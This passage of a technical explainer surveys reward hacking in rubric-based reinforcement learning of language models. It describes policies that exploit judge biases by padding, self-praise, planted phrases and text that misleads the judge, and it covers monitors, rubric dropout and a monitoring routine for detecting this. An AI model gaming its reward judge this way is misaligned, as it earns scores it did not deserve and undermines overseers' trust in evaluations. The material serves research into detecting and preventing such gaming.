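Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric, which would be the direct test. When they compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was essentially unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The longer responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

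### Can judges without a rubric be the standard?

Even the judges without a rubric had instructions that listed five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and based the correctness rating on the number of false claims. These judges also had to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate response, which put the trained policy at a disadvantage. That standard is reasonable for patients, since one wrong dose can do harm even in an otherwise correct response, but a specialist might prefer the fuller response. The study did not have people compare the two.

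The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. HealthBench's criteria can't explain the smaller drop in this rating, because the policy never trained on them and the judges without a rubric didn't see them. Mahmoud and colleagues still link the weaker pattern to those criteria being more balanced, with 22.5% by weight absence-based.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence that such training can do harm, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. A small model trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria physicians had agreed on. Its response to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the agreed criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice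 to see a doctor not be buried in text.

The same study had two models compare pairs of responses without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's response in 65.7% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 93.6%. In science they disagreed almost completely, at 1.2% and 90.3%. In creative writing, both nearly always preferred the trained model's response. So the reversal doesn't happen in every field, and a single judge without a rubric is too unreliable to be the standard.

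*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss to adding up criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision by meeting easy extra criteria. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if every criterion in it was met, raised the physician score from 26.0 to 34.9. Making the responses 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. None of the changes to the reward brought the score back to 54.1 while preserving the gains in coverage.

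When judges with and without the list disagree, people should read the responses. The disagreement alone doesn't prove that the policy has become worse.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases the policy exploits or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from June, solved this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is:

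reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if it finds a planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on each of two datasets, for eight runs in total.

In six of them, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the total reward rose while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The team dated the start of the hacking to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed set thresholds.

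They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
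| Instruction following | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, the policy found features sooner if they already tended to appear in good responses. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training on real quality also makes such features more common. If the pattern holds, a policy would exploit a judge's preference for headings, for example, early in training, because many good responses have them.

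The damage was sometimes severe. When the planted feature was self-praise, the HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4. Yet some of the affected policies did as well as before on Arena-Hard, so a general chat benchmark could fail to show the problem.

The team then built an agent to find when the hacking began, using the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics in the training log. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is and counts how often it occurs. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average and by 82 in one run. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real judges also have several biases at once, and there is no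 clean score to compare theirs with.

### Grading on a changing part of the list

A model gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since GRPO's comparison would be meaningless if one response were graded on its facts and another on its clarity. An opening summary that earns credit for "well organised" then raises the reward only on steps that keep that criterion.

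GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on prompts and rubrics outside the training set. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
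| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given a better policy than training with dropout to step 600. On ResearchQA, it would have scored about 14 points higher, because both dropout runs had fallen to about 53 by then. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford frequent grading by a stronger judge and so doesn't know when to stop training.

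The medical gains may also be chance. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, removing half the criteria raised the HealthBench-Hard score late in training from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The team repeated a run only for this model size and subject, so the seven-point gain on ResearchQA, though more convincing, rests on one run per setting.

Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late HealthBench-Hard score to 27.7, probably because too little of the rubric was left. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, scored even lower, at 27.0. This fits the earlier concern that POW3R can amplify a judge's errors, although Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a simplified version.

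Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear on only 12.5% of steps. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. In the paper's main comparison, block removal improved the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but in the other pair of runs on the medical setting, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

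### Negative criteria

There is little evidence that adding criteria that penalise faults helps if rubrics mostly reward adding things. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, model-written pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports slightly better results on reasoning tasks, where training on pitfalls alone gave 71.97% accuracy, positive suggestions alone gave 71.39%, and combining both with bonus items gave 72.53%.

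*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes criteria aimed at reward hacking. Without them, the policy wrote overlong responses or added odd text that misled the judge. The paper gives examples of this but no measurements.

Each clause tested in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a whole group of criteria. The clauses raised the physician score from 34.5 to 36.8, though the difference could be due to chance. The result was clearer in a test on unchanged policies, where adding a needless high-risk medical test to a response raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with these clauses by 5.8.

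A negative weight doesn't always discourage padding. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from looking at a phone. The rubric deducts five points from a response that doesn't recommend getting professional help if certain symptoms get worse. The policy can avoid this penalty only by writing more. To check whether a rubric is balanced, developers should count how many criteria require adding content and how many require leaving it out, regardless of the signs of the weights.

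Negative criteria also cover only the faults that their writer thought of. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a policy that assigned diagnosis codes and listed the external cause of an injury as the principal diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the policy met all four criteria because they required only that the code appear. A general principle such as "Does it contain any false statement?" covers errors that nobody predicted, although the judge then has to verify every claim in the response.

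### A monitoring routine

The numbers in this routine are suggestions. Before training, the team runs the deletion test on 300 responses and has people check a sample of the edits. It also adds irrelevant advice to some good responses and removes the most important recommendation from others. If either change fails to lower the reward, the list of checks needs repair. *RubricArmor* (2026) also argues for repairing rubrics before training, as a complement to methods such as dropout.

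During training, the team logs every prompt, response and verdict, along with the reward, the response length and each check's share of yeses. A check whose share of yeses jumps within a few dozen steps is worth inspecting, because the policy may have learned a stock phrase that satisfies it.

Every 25 steps, the current policy responds to the same 300 prompts, which the team keeps out of training. The training judge and a panel of three stronger models grade these responses with the list, which gives both scores and the exploitation rate. Then, without the list, the panel compares each response with the original model's, in both orders and with no instruction to favour short or long responses. This takes 900 panel calls with the list and 1,800 without. A team that can't afford these calls can track the self-internalization gap and use the panel when the gap stops closing.

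| Training judge's score | Panel's score with the list | Panel's preference without the list | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | trained policy | real improvement | continue |
| rises | flat or falls | either | false yeses | stop; replace the judge or reword the checks |
| rises | rises | original model | incomplete list | pause; have people compare the responses |
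| flat | flat | no change | nothing left to learn from this list | stop or update the list |

The panel may share the training judge's mistakes, so at a few checkpoints people should also compare 100 pairs of responses without seeing the list, whatever the panel's scores. They should also read some of the highest-scoring responses from early and late in training side by side, because a repeated phrase is easy to overlook in a single response.

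The team should fix its stopping rules in advance. For example, it could evaluate the model every 50 steps, stop after two consecutive evaluations without a new best score from the panel using the list, and return to the best version. On Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench scores, this rule would have stopped the weak-judge medical run at step 300 and returned to step 200, its actual peak. The strong-judge run would have continued to step 450 and returned to step 350.

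A second rule applies when the panel compares responses without the list. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 points, so if the panel prefers the trained policy's responses on fewer than 44% of the prompts, the team should pause training until people have compared the responses. If those people also prefer the original model's responses, the team should go back to the last checkpoint where they didn't, and add what they found missing to the list before training again. The final evaluation needs new prompts, because the checkpoint that scores best out of many on the same 300 prompts does so partly by luck.
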